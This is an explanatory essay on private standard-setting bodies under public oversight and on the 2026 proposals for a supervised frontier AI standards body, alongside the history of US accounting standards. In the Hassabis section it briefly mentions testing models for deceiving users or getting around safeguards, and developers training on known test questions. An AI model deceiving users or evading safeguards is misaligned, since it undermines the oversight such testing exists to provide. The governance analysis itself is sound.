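# Private standard-setters under public oversight as models for frontier AI good practice

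## How a private body comes to write binding rules

In several industries a private body writes the rules that firms must follow, and a public authority decides whether those rules stand. American stockbrokers, auditors and electricity companies work under some version of this arrangement. The private body that regulates stockbrokers is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). In *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (2026), the legal researcher Mark Thomas recounts that Google, Google DeepMind's chief executive Demis Hassabis and, reportedly, the US Treasury Secretary backed a similar body for frontier AI during 2026. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the few companies that develop them.

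Safety laws often require a firm to do what is reasonable, or to follow good practice, rather than list specific precautions. Good practice means the safeguards that a regulator or court expects of competent firms in the field. If a court judges an AI developer against good practice, whoever wrote that practice has in effect written the developer's legal duty. At present, developers write much of it themselves, in the safety frameworks they publish for their own models.

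California has built a law on those frameworks. Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), reproduced in the legislation archive AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), puts its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The developer chooses the safeguards and the thresholds at which a model's abilities count as dangerous. If it breaks its own framework, the state attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. But the developer can rewrite the framework, so long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The legislature took the idea from the industry, and the bill's findings describe these frameworks as something the major developers had already made "an industry best practice".

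SB 53 requires a framework to describe how the company has incorporated national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices", according to the California Governor's Office (2025). The law does not name any, so the developer again chooses which to use. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, reports that New York and Illinois also have frontier AI laws built around safety frameworks.

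European rules have a similar effect through a code of practice that developers can sign to show how they meet the EU's AI Act. In the code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (European Commission, 2025), signatories accept that they will often need "to adopt at least the state of the art". In a field with a handful of leading firms, the state of the art is mostly what those firms do. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compared developers' frameworks with international risk-management standards and found gaps in both. The frameworks had concrete triggers for testing, but often didn't state what counted as a risk or why thresholds were set where they were. The international standards had a more careful method, which other hazardous industries had refined over decades, but they were abstract and their publishers update them too slowly for frontier AI.

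### When a private standard counts in law

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), has worked out when an industry's own standard should bind it. British employers must reduce risks to a level "as low as reasonably practicable", which means an employer must adopt a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Inspectors seldom weigh cost against risk from scratch. They ask whether the firm has followed relevant good practice, which HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* (2003) defines as risk-control standards "judged and recognised by HSE as satisfying the law" when a firm applies them suitably to the case.

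Much of the material that HSE can recognise as good practice is private. Its list of sources includes documents from standards organisations such as ISO, guidance agreed by a trade federation or professional institution, and even unwritten practice that is firmly established in a sector. Before recognising any of these, HSE asks whether the practice takes account of risks to society as well as to individuals, whether it removes hazards at source before relying on procedures and protective equipment, and whether its scope is clear. Once HSE has recognised a private document, inspectors expect firms to apply it "as a minimum", and a firm that prefers another method must show that the remaining risk is no greater.

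Recognition also limits what a few ambitious firms can impose on the rest. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* tells its staff not to enforce a stricter standard merely because some employers have adopted it. HSE must first evaluate and recognise the practice, and until then those employers may return to the accepted level. In California, by contrast, a company's self-imposed standard binds that company, at least until the company rewrites it, but not its competitors, so the more cautious developer takes on the larger legal duty. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls for a federal law to add this recognition step. The law would let agencies start a formal standard-setting process, draw on the best of the industry's commitments and hold companies to the result.

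The British method has two limits, both of which plausibly apply to frontier AI. Under HSE's guidance, if a new technology has no relevant good practice, inspectors go back to comparing the risk with the cost of reducing it. The guidance also warns that following good practice may not be enough where one event could harm large numbers of people. An authority that recognised a private AI standard would therefore still need its own staff who could identify what the standard had missed.

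### Writing, checking and punishing

A standard-setter is a body that writes rules or technical requirements for firms, whether or not it enforces them. A self-regulatory organisation, or SRO, is a private, industry-funded body that both writes and enforces rules for that industry's firms. A supervising agency is the public authority with legal power over a private standard-setter. *Double Deference in Administrative Law* (Hammond, 2016), a study of American SROs, distinguishes SROs from other standard-setters by their power to enforce. When an agency adopts a standard-setter's text as federal law, the agency enforces it. An SRO can discipline its members directly, and where the law requires membership to do business, expulsion closes the firm.

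Different parties can write the rules, check whether firms comply, and punish those that do not, though discussion of private standard-setters tends to treat these three jobs as one. Under the British system, a standards organisation may write the text, HSE's inspectors check compliance, and the courts punish violations. In California, the developer writes its own framework and reports on its own compliance, and the attorney general brings any case against it. FINRA does all three jobs for stockbrokers, and a federal agency serves as what the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls "the public backstop". Thomas found that enforcement was the least developed part of the 2026 proposals for AI. The proposals broadly agreed that a new body should set standards for models before release, but did not describe who would check compliance or what would happen when a developer contested a finding.

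Existing bodies divide the work in several ways:

| Private body | What it does | Public authority |
|---|---|---|
| Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) | Writes US accounting standards and leaves enforcement to others | Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) |
| Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) | Writes rules for stockbrokers, inspects them and disciplines them | SEC |
| Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) | Writes standards for the auditors of public companies, inspects the auditors and disciplines them | SEC |
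| North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) | Writes and enforces reliability standards for the electric grid | Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) |
| Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority (HISA) | Writes and enforces safety and anti-doping rules for US thoroughbred racing | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) |
| Joint Commission | Inspects and accredits hospitals against its own standards | Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) |
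| CEN and CENELEC | Write European technical standards, including standards to support the AI Act | European Commission |

### What a supervising agency can do to a private rule

The persistent worry about all such bodies is capture, in which a rule-maker serves the firms it regulates at the public's expense. Scholars usually treat capture as a failure of a government agency, but Hammond points out that in an SRO, industry control is "an intentional design choice". Protection against capture therefore has to come from the agency that oversees the SRO, and the powers of these agencies vary considerably by statute.

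Suppose a private body for frontier AI adopts a rule that, before releasing a new model, a developer must give outside testers thirty days to try to make it assist a cyberattack. The supervising agency thinks thirty days is too short and wants sixty. Its options depend on which of these powers it holds, listed roughly from weakest to strongest.

1. Observe. The agency can read the draft, attend meetings and publish its objections, and the thirty days stand. An agency could do little more about the rules of the standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.
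2. Recognise. The agency can declare that a developer which completes the thirty-day test has met its legal duty on that point. If it withholds recognition, the body's members may go on using the rule, but they cannot count on it to satisfy the agency.
3. Approve or reject. The rule has no force until the agency agrees to it. Rejection may leave developers with no required test at all, so an agency that wants sixty days might well settle for thirty.
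4. Remand. The agency sends the rule back for more work, with its reasons, but does not rewrite it. The body may return some months later with thirty-five days.
5. Order a rule on a named subject. This helps when the private body has written nothing: the agency can demand a proposal on cyberattack testing. FERC can require NERC to propose a standard on a specific matter, though Thomas notes that it cannot impose consequences for an inadequate response.
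6. Edit or delete. The agency strikes out "thirty" and writes "sixty", or removes the rule from the book. The SEC can "abrogate, add to, and delete from" the rules of the SROs under it, but rarely edits them.
7. Write the rule itself. The agency issues its own sixty-day requirement, whatever the private body has or has not done. Hammond found that courts and scholars often assume every supervising agency keeps this power, when some statutes withhold it.
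8. Dismiss the board. The agency removes the people who keep proposing thirty days, which affects every later rule as well as this one.

An override is any power to reject, change, delete or replace a private body's rule. In the United States, some override is a constitutional requirement under the private nondelegation doctrine, which lets a private body help regulate others only if a public authority keeps the final say.

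Advocates of these bodies do not always want the agency to have more power. Thomas would let an AI supervisor veto candidates for the board but not remove sitting members, because the US president can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will and could influence the board through them. He would give the supervisor more power over rules, letting it request a rule by a statutory deadline and impose its own if the private body failed to respond adequately. The agency might seldom need to impose a rule, since the industry would rather write the rules itself.

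The timing of approval can matter as much as the power to refuse it. At FINRA, minor rule changes take effect on publication, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse them (Thomas 2026, *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*). If an AI standard-setter shortened a required test to thirty days and this counted as a minor change, developers could release models under the shorter test while the agency was still reviewing it.

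### The case for and against private rule-writing

The usual case for private rule-writing starts from expertise. Much of what a regulator would need to know about a frontier model is proprietary or known only to the people who trained it, and Thomas argues that government hiring rules make such people hard to recruit. He puts the pay of a high-quality AI engineer at roughly $1 million a year. A self-regulatory organization (SRO) can pay that from industry fees, without waiting for Congress to appropriate it. FINRA's fee-funded budget of $1.3 billion is almost as large as the SEC's. An SRO can also revise a test far faster than a legislature can amend a statute. And because its rules bind every member, a developer that spends longer on safety need not fall behind one that doesn't. Mueller and Yoo (2026) make a more modest case for voluntary consensus standards, as the most promising "second-best"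 when ideal governance is out of reach. Thomas concedes a weakness in the argument for an SRO, which is that Congress could in theory give an ordinary agency the same pay, funding and speed. He replies that Congress has never done so, and has repeatedly set up SROs that have them. His observation about American politics is fair, but it does not show that private drafting produces better rules.

Critics' first objection is the conflict of interest. Hammond explains that an industry regulating itself has reasons to discourage participation by the people the rules should protect, to lower standards to the lowest common denominator, and to use the rules against weaker competitors. The danger to competitors looks greater in AI, where an SRO might have a dozen members against FINRA's more than 3,000. Thomas answers that compliance costs hardly matter to firms already spending billions on computing,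 but this does not address a rule that happens to forbid a rival's way of building or releasing models. *Governing AI Without Agencies*, an article broadly in favour of SROs, treats antitrust law as the main limit on them. Critics also object that private bodies are less accountable, because outsiders find their procedures harder to follow and to join. Hammond also found that supervising agencies tend to defer to their SROs and that courts then defer to the agencies, so a rule can take effect without either examining it closely. Expertise settles only some of what an SRO decides. *Regulatory Markets*, an article on the limits of existing AI governance, describes many of the choices as "deeply value-laden". Engineers can estimate what another thirty days of testing would catch, but their expertise cannot settle how much risk the public should bear in exchange for an earlier release, and developers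 have a stake in that decision.

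## The 2026 proposals for a supervised standards body for frontier AI

Thomas first proposed a FINRA for AI in the legal publication Lawfare in April 2026, because he was concerned that competition was eroding safety. Anthropic had dropped a safety commitment on new models, saying it made little sense to bind itself while rivals were "blazing ahead", and OpenAI had cut the time it spent testing models before release. Thomas wanted Congress to make every developer above certain thresholds join one self-regulatory body under a new federal agency. He had in mind the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that coordinates work on risk and whose members included every major developer except Elon Musk's xAI.

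In June the Trump administration gave developers a reason to want more predictable oversight. The Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit its next release. Officials lifted both restrictions within weeks after informal negotiations, according to *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026). That month Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each published a framework for federal AI law, but only Google adopted the FINRA structure. The companies' chief executives also disagreed. A speaker on a Lawfare podcast said each had proposed a different model, including an international one based on nuclear governance that OpenAI's Sam Altman set out in the Financial Times.

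Hassabis published his own plan on 14 July and won praise from Altman, Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella. Three days later Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar one. By early August the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group, had also listed Senator Dave McCormick as a supporter, but the supporters did not all back the same plan.

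### Google's FARO

Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposes a frontier AI regulatory organization, or FARO. A company would become a member by developing a frontier model, which could at first be defined as any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold California uses. Google considers training compute a poor measure of danger and wants a test of capabilities to replace it promptly. The test would assess whether a model could meaningfully help with a cyberattack or give expert-level help in making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Either the FARO or the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, would write it.

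The board would include both independent directors and industry representatives, but Google does not specify the ratio. The industry would fund the body, which could pay market salaries and employ people with security clearances.

Google would begin with what it calls procedural audits. Each developer would publish a safety framework, and an independent auditor would check once a year whether the developer had followed it. Before releasing a materially new model, the developer would also attest to the FARO that it had followed its framework and applied appropriate standards for testing. At this stage nobody would check whether the framework itself was adequate, so a developer that set a lax threshold for dangerous capabilities would pass as long as it respected that threshold.

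Substantive audits would come later, once the FARO had adopted technical standards. It could then require developers to have independent auditors examine their models against those standards. Google sets no date for this.

Auditors would work from a predefined set of documents, and the company could respond and plan corrections before the report was final. The report would then go to the FARO in confidence and would not be published. Google argues that a public report could expose trade secrets or show attackers where a company's security is weak. These risks are real, but a public summary without the sensitive details would avoid most of them, and Google does not propose one.

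Google suggests the Commerce, Treasury or Energy Department as the supervising agency. It says existing industry regulators operate under the "ultimate veto" of a government agency, and it presents the FARO as another such regulator. It doesn't explain how the agency would use the veto or whether the agency could write its own rules.

### Hassabis's standards body

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposes a standards body that would choose a set of benchmarks, or standardised tests of ability, and class any model that scored above certain thresholds as "Frontier-class". The rules could cover any such model, whatever its country of origin and whether or not the public can download it. Models below the thresholds would be exempt. The board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers, and industry would provide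 most of the funding.

At first, developers would voluntarily share each frontier model with the body up to 30 days before release. As written, 30 days is a maximum, so a developer that shared its model only a week before release would still be taking part. The body would test for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology, and for signs that a model deceives its users or tries to get around its safeguards. Federal agencies and the US national laboratories would join the tests related to national security. Once the process had been shown to work, a frontier model would have to pass before its developer could release it in the United States. Hassabis does not say who would decide that the process was ready, or what score would count as a pass.

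Developers would help design the first tests. A developer that knows the questions can train its model on them, even by accident, and its score then no longer measures what the model can do. Hassabis therefore wants the body to build enough expertise to write "held-out" tests, which developers never see in advance. The body would also replace tests that are no longer useful, perhaps every quarter at the start.

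Hassabis would let the body coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers in an emergency. Competitors who agree to slow down together risk breaking antitrust law, and Thomas thinks Congress would have to create an exception for safety coordination. Hassabis doesn't discuss antitrust in his essay, and he says little about the government's role beyond describing the body as "federally overseen" and comparing it to FINRA.

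### The Bessent plan

The administration's version is known mainly from Bloomberg's anonymous sources. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a reprint of Bloomberg's report, describes an independent regulator that would report to the SEC. The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, was reviewing the plan, and President Trump had not yet seen it. Its sponsors hoped to satisfy both banks worried about AI-assisted cyberattacks and developers annoyed by the events of June. The plan would give both industries a larger part in setting safety standards, a role that none of the other plans gives the financial industry.

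Bloomberg could not establish which tests the regulator would require, who would pay for it or what the SEC would do. Congress has given the SEC, FERC (for the electric grid) and the FTC (for horse racing) explicit authority to oversee self-regulatory organisations, though Fortune (2026) wrongly called the SEC the only federal agency with that authority. The SEC has the most experience, but Thomas points out that it lacks the technical staff, and the facilities for classified work, to judge whether a model could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon.

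### Thomas's design

Thomas published a much fuller design on 30 July that differs from his April proposal in several ways. In April he proposed giving every member company a seat on the board. By July he preferred to have the companies elect a smaller number of industry representatives, so that no single company could easily push through a rule that suited it. Independent board members would outnumber these representatives by two or three seats.

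A nominating committee with an independent majority would propose each candidate for an independent board seat. The candidate would then need the support of a majority of the sitting independent members and a majority of the industry members. Thomas wants people whom the industry respects, but his rule would also let the industry members block any candidate they expected to be too strict. The supervising agency could also veto a candidate, though it couldn't install one whom the industry had refused.

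Thomas would build that agency out of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department unit that tests frontier models. The agency would have to approve every new rule, and could also request a rule or, if necessary, impose one. Because Thomas worries about a politicised agency as well as a captured board, he would confine the agency's edits to subjects listed in the statute, require it to give reasons, and let the courts settle disputes. The agency would also decide which companies count as frontier developers, because the standards body's existing members would be tempted to draw the line to their own advantage.

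Enforcement staff, separate from the technical staff who design the tests, would audit a developer's choice of data, its training methods and its monitoring after release. The testing rules would also cover models that a company uses only internally. In an example Thomas gave in April, a new model scores above the danger threshold on a test of biological knowledge, so its developer must run further safety tests before release. If the developer releases the model without running them, the body can suspend it and impose a fine. The July version would leave suspensions and large fines mostly to the agency, and the body would order lighter measures, such as extra testing. A developer could appeal to the board, then to the agency and finally to a federal court.

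Thomas also changed his funding proposal from fees on developers, in his first article, to a levy on companies that supply computing power, in his second. The levy would have a minimum and a maximum set by statute, and the companies would pass the cost on to their customers. This would spread the cost more widely and weaken any one developer's influence over the budget. However, the funding would not be fully separate from developers, because Google both develops frontier models and sells computing power.

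Foreign developers would have to follow the rules but could not vote on them. US cloud companies could offer a foreign model only after the body had certified it. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are harder to control because their developers may have no reason to cooperate. For these models, the agency would make the rules itself and keep a register of those that had passed its tests. A US company using a registered model would have to attest, under penalty, that it had not altered the model to weaken its safeguards.

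The full scheme needs an act of Congress. Thomas suggests that in the meantime the president could use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers, with immunity from antitrust suits. The resulting body would submit its testing guidelines to CAISI for approval, and the government could refuse to buy from developers that did not follow them.

### Keeping the standards in public hands

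OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) takes a different view, arguing that democratic governments, not private companies alone, must ultimately determine the rules. It proposes that Congress turn the shared elements of the California, New York and Illinois laws into a national framework, which would replace state laws on the same risks. Congress would also make CAISI permanent, with secure funding, faster hiring and access to classified computers. CAISI would write safety standards and certify the outside firms that assess developers.

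Once CAISI had enough staff and equipment, the most capable models would have to undergo its evaluation before public release. CAISI would recommend safeguards but could not stop a release. The developer would decide whether to go ahead, and would publish the findings and its own response to them. If CAISI missed its statutory deadline, even for lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty, so the timetable would favour the developer whenever Congress underfunded CAISI. Hassabis's private body, by contrast, would eventually run a test that a model had to pass.

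Americans for Responsible Innovation also wants public agencies to have final authority and to turn the industry's commitments into binding standards. Ramzanali and Lenhart would go further and create a new expert agency that would also cover competition and data protection. They argue that rules for a few frontier developers will always be incomplete, because AI also depends on cloud computing, app stores and data brokers that Congress never properly regulated.

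States have begun to involve outside assessors without setting up an industry body. Illinois will soon require frontier developers to hire independent auditors, and California will begin designating and overseeing organisations that verify AI risks. The version of the California bill that Thomas examined in April had a government commission set the standards for these verifiers. He objected that developers had no direct role in writing the standards, and thought this would make the standards poorly informed and slow to change. Denying developers a direct role would, however, appeal to anyone worried that the industry might capture the standard-setting process.

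### SAFA and the Joint Commitment

OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body that grew out of Hassabis's proposal. Stan (2026) writes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the companies had first wanted federal oversight. The White House had drafted an executive order, but it did not win enough support inside the administration. On 24 September The Information reported that the three companies were going ahead on their own and hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. It was provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA.

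李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese-language account of that reporting, says that the executive order stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang opposed it. It adds that the White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards within the industry before the government became more involved. The lack of a supervisor was therefore at least partly the government's choice, though a body without one still differs greatly from OpenAI's position in June.

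According to 李, SAFA would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents, specify how companies should carry out their existing voluntary commitments, and accredit auditors. The working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. CAISI already does some of this work, but some members doubted that it had the resources to keep up. The group also had not settled who could join. SAFA would set the benchmarks that determine which models need evaluation. Its planners did not expect the first round to include Meta or many open-source developers, though they could be included later if they built a sufficiently capable model.

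The group was considering prominent people to run SAFA, including former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice and Arati Prabhakar, who directed White House science policy under President Biden. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who founded the AI evaluation organisation METR, and Paul Christiano, an adviser to CAISI who also sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. The group had not yet approached everyone on the list. Respected leaders might well make SAFA more independent of its founders. As Stan noted, however, nobody had set out its enforcement powers, and without a statute it could not compel a developer to join.

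The White House announced an agreement of its own on 30 September. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a four-point "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" after meeting President Trump. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the companies promised internal controls to monitor what their models can do and keep them from hacking other systems. They also agreed to outside assessment and to have an independent committee of each company's board review reports on the controls. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcing it.

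Meta and Nvidia were both willing to sign the commitment, although their chief executives had opposed a regulator. Zuckerberg told reporters it was "a start". But Trump still opposed federal legislation, and Congress was deadlocked. When Ramzanali and Lenhart wrote on 2 December, a FINRA for AI was still one of several ideas under discussion, alongside compulsory testing and public support for independent evaluators.

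### Which proposals include a public override

Thomas's proposal is the only design for a private body that sets out an override in detail. Google's includes a veto but does not explain it. Hassabis's proposal and the Bessent plan provide for oversight but do not specify what the overseer could do to a rule. SAFA and the Joint Commitment have no override. OpenAI's June plan doesn't need one for its standards, since a public agency would write them, but the developer would decide whether to release a model.

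| Proposal | Who sets the standards | Power of the public authority |
|---|---|---|
| Thomas (July) | Self-regulatory body with an independent majority | Approves every rule; can order a proposal and write its own if the body fails |
| Google's FARO | Industry-funded body with a mixed board | Veto, with no further detail |
| Hassabis | Mostly industry-funded body with independent experts on its board | Federal oversight, with no stated power over rules |
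| Bessent plan | Regulator reporting to the SEC, with industry input | Unclear when Bloomberg reported it |
| OpenAI's stronger CAISI | Federal agency | Writes standards and evaluates models, but cannot block a release |
| SAFA | Body founded by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic | None |
| Joint Commitment | Each company, within four agreed points | None |

### Objections to the proposals

Some opponents reject the need for a regulator. Zuckerberg reportedly told Trump in a private call that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea. Huang, whose company sells the chips developers use to train their models, said in September that predictions of AI destroying humanity were "not grounded on science". Thomas would answer that the government has already shown it will intervene without a regulator, as it did in June, and that this leaves companies with no settled procedure to rely on. This is a fair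 argument against the status quo, but it supports an ordinary public agency equally well. To justify a private body instead, supporters usually argue that it could act faster. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) defends the idea on the grounds that frontier AI moves faster than federal rulemaking, though the same outlet had published a case for abolishing FINRA a year earlier.

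Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to who would write them. In a blog post on 13 September, he accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports. According to 李, some people in the industry similarly worried that SAFA would become a barrier to entry, particularly for open-source developers.

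Hassabis's plan gives smaller developers some protection by exempting smaller models and putting open-source representatives on the board. The exemption would protect a company like Cohere until its models reach the frontier, when it would have to meet standards that its larger rivals had helped to write. Thomas goes further by not letting the industry define "frontier developer" and by having members elect their representatives. But his safeguards depend on a statute and a supervising agency, and SAFA would have neither.

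The Cato Institute warns that if federal law made certification a condition of release, expelling a developer or blocking its model could keep the company out of the market entirely. A voluntary SAFA could do less damage to a competitor than a captured FARO, but it could also do less about a developer that ignored it.

In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...* (2026), former Treasury official Graham Steele draws on the history of financial regulation. He allows self-regulatory bodies a narrow role but warns against locking in a system that favours a few incumbents and their investors. Ramzanali and Lenhart contrast AI with finance, where FINRA enforces securities laws that Congress passed and the SEC supervises FINRA under those same laws. They also cite Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation. It doubts that FINRA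 polices brokers adequately even with those laws and SEC supervision, and expects an AI version without a supervising agency to be weaker still.

Thomas's design does have an agency behind it, but that agency would have no comparable set of federal AI safety laws to enforce, so the private body's rules would make up most of the law on the subject. Thomas counts this as a strength, because Congress would only have to build the institution and could leave the technical details to people who understand them. If Steele is right, Congress would also have to write at least the basic duties of developers itself.

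Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy make the most detailed criticism in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations on 23 July, though they think a FINRA-style body under the SEC could be reasonable. Their main worry is its funding, which they compare to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when the companies issuing securities paid the agencies that rated them. A majority of public members on the board may not be enough protection, because those members can develop conflicts of interest over time.

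Nguyen and colleagues would therefore divide the work and fund each part separately. Developers would pay for shared testing tools, research institutes and civil-society groups would carry out the evaluations, and no industry money would go towards defining what counts as "safe" or "tested". Thomas's levy on computing power would not satisfy them, since it is still industry money. They don't say who would pay for the standards, and public funding would bring back the dependence on Congress that Thomas is trying to avoid.

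They also point to difficulties that FINRA never faced. Evaluators now see a model only when its developer lets them, under a confidentiality agreement and one release at a time. The authors want developers to commit money and access for several years, including access to unreleased models, so that a company could not quietly withdraw either. An AI evaluator's findings might also be national security secrets, and a body with early access to every leading model would be an obvious target for spies. The authors would prepare for these risks by publishing general ratings, giving detailed findings only to the developer and classifying the most dangerous details. Google's plan also protects the details but does not include a public rating.

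Their last concern is whether anyone can yet test these models well enough. Benchmarks become too easy as models improve, nobody reports the uncertainty in test results, and a developer may change a model after it has passed. For now, they would certify a developer's processes and its continuous monitoring, and describe any early evaluation as provisional. This is closer to Google's procedural audits than to the pass mark that Hassabis hopes to introduce quickly. But a process audit is only as demanding as the process it checks, and under Google's plan each developer would at first write its own.

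## Accounting standards: the FASB under the SEC

Until the 1930s, American companies largely chose how to calculate their own profits, much as AI developers now choose which of a model's abilities count as dangerous. After the crash of 1929, Congress passed the Securities Act of 1933 and the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which let the SEC prescribe accounting methods for companies that sell securities to the public. The SEC still has this power, but it has left private bodies to write most of the standards.

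Disputes over accounts soon took up much of the commissioners' time. In 1937 one of them, Robert Healy, warned that some company practices "menace the welfare of capitalism", a remark quoted in the SEC Historical Society's *Disclosure or Correction?* The next year the SEC announced that a company could not cure bad accounting by disclosing it, and that accounting methods would need "substantial authoritative support". According to the Society's *The Partnership is Encouraged*, the accountants' professional institute responded to this need by expanding its Committee on Accounting Procedure and letting it issue pronouncements.

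The profession replaced the committee in 1959 with an Accounting Principles Board, whose members were volunteers with full-time jobs in accounting firms or industry. The board had trouble enforcing its decisions. In 1962 it told companies to spread the benefit of a new tax credit over the life of the equipment they had bought. Many companies wanted to count the whole credit as profit at once, and within weeks the SEC allowed either method. When the board tried again in 1971, Congress passed a law that guaranteed companies the choice.

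In 1972, a study group led by Francis Wheat, a former SEC commissioner, recommended a smaller and more independent standard-setter, and the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) opened the following year. In December 1973, the SEC issued Accounting Series Release 150, which committed it to treating the FASB's standards as authoritative unless it decided otherwise.

### Appointments, votes and money

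The FASB has seven full-time members, who serve five-year terms, renewable once, and must cut their ties with former employers. A separate body, the Financial Accounting Foundation, appoints them and oversees the budget, but its trustees do not vote on standards. The board publishes each proposal as an "exposure draft", invites public comment and decides by majority vote. SEC staff read the comments, attend the board's meetings and hearings, and raise any concerns with the board, as SEC chairman Arthur Levitt (1994) explained in a letter to a senator. The SEC can therefore influence a standard well before the vote.

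Companies have tried to influence the board through the foundation. In 1996 the Financial Executives Institute, which represented corporate finance chiefs, proposed changes that the SEC saw as an attempt by companies to control the foundation. Levitt threatened to withdraw the SEC's recognition of the FASB unless most trustees represented the public interest. The SEC Historical Society's *Financial Accounting Standards Board* records that the foundation conceded that July. Representatives of the public and people who use accounts became the majority, and only a quarter of the trustees came from companies that prepare accounts.

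Congress wrote the arrangement into law in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after the frauds at Enron and WorldCom. The Act created the PCAOB to oversee auditors, and its Section 108 lets the SEC recognise a private body's standards as "generally accepted" if the body meets certain conditions. Most of the body's trustees must have had no association with an accounting firm for at least two years. The body must deal promptly with new problems, decide by majority vote and consider whether to align its standards with international ones. The SEC must also find that the body can improve financial reporting and protect investors. None of these conditions limits the number of trustees from the companies whose accounts the standards govern, so the Act did not secure what Levitt had won in 1996.

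The SEC (2003) found in a policy statement that the FASB met the Act's conditions. Companies must follow the FASB's standards unless the SEC directs otherwise. The SEC can still write accounting rules itself, and the Act allows it to recognise another private body as well. The foundation should tell the SEC whom it plans to appoint and consider the SEC's views, but it makes the final choice. The SEC also expects the board to take up issues the SEC refers to it, but promises not to dictate a project's result as long as investors are protected.

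The Act also changed the FASB's funding. Until then, the foundation was funded by publication sales and donations, mostly from accounting firms. Companies also gave substantial sums, while investors gave very little. A donor unhappy with a standard could stop giving. Section 109 of the Act replaced the donations with an annual support fee that public companies must pay by law. Each company's share depends on its market value. The total may not exceed the board's "recoverable budget expenses", and the SEC reviews it every year.

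Most of the money still comes from companies that have to follow the standards, but a company can no longer pay less because it dislikes a standard. The SEC Historical Society saw it as a drawback that the fee made the board more dependent on the government.

### Oil and gas, 1977–1978

A 1975 energy law directed the SEC to see that oil and gas companies followed proper accounting practices, and allowed it to rely on the FASB to develop them. The companies were split about evenly between two methods, successful efforts and full costing, which differ in how they treat wells that find nothing.

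Suppose a company drills ten wells at $5 million each and finds oil in two. Under successful efforts, it counts the $40 million spent on dry wells as an expense immediately and records only the $10 million spent on productive wells as an asset. Under full costing, it records all $50 million as an asset and charges the cost against profits over later years.

In December 1977 the FASB decided that every company should use successful efforts. Small producers, who mostly used full costing, expected the change to make their profits lower and more erratic, and feared this would make it harder to raise money for exploration. They won support from members of Congress, the Department of Energy and the FTC. In August 1978 the SEC overruled the FASB and allowed both methods, as the SEC Historical Society's *Oil and Gas* recounts. The FASB suspended its standard the following February.

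The SEC said it would prefer a third method, based on the current value of a company's reserves. Standard Oil of California's audit committee called this "radical, untested and impractical", and the SEC later dropped it. Both original methods remain acceptable today, so investors still cannot directly compare explorers that use different methods.

The SEC explained that the 1975 law had given it a special duty to find a solution and that it still supported the FASB. This explanation was less convincing because the law had also expressly allowed the SEC to rely on the FASB. But the small producers had a reasonable case, because a uniform rule would have suited the larger companies that already followed it and might have reduced competition in exploration. Smaller AI developers have made much the same complaint about standards written by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

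### Employee stock options, 1993–2004

A stock option lets an employee buy a company's shares later at a price fixed now. Under a 1972 rule, a company measured the cost of an ordinary option by its intrinsic value, the amount by which the share price exceeded the option's fixed price on the day of the grant. Companies therefore recorded no cost for an option granted at the market price. Such an option is still worth something, because the employee gains if the shares rise and loses nothing if they fall. An outside investor would pay for the same right, and an option-pricing model can estimate how much.

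Suppose a hypothetical company earns $50 million a year before tax and before any charge for options. Its shares trade at $30, and it grants employees two million options to buy shares at that price. Employees earn the options by staying four years. A pricing model values each option at $12.

| | Old rule | Fair value |
|---|---|---|
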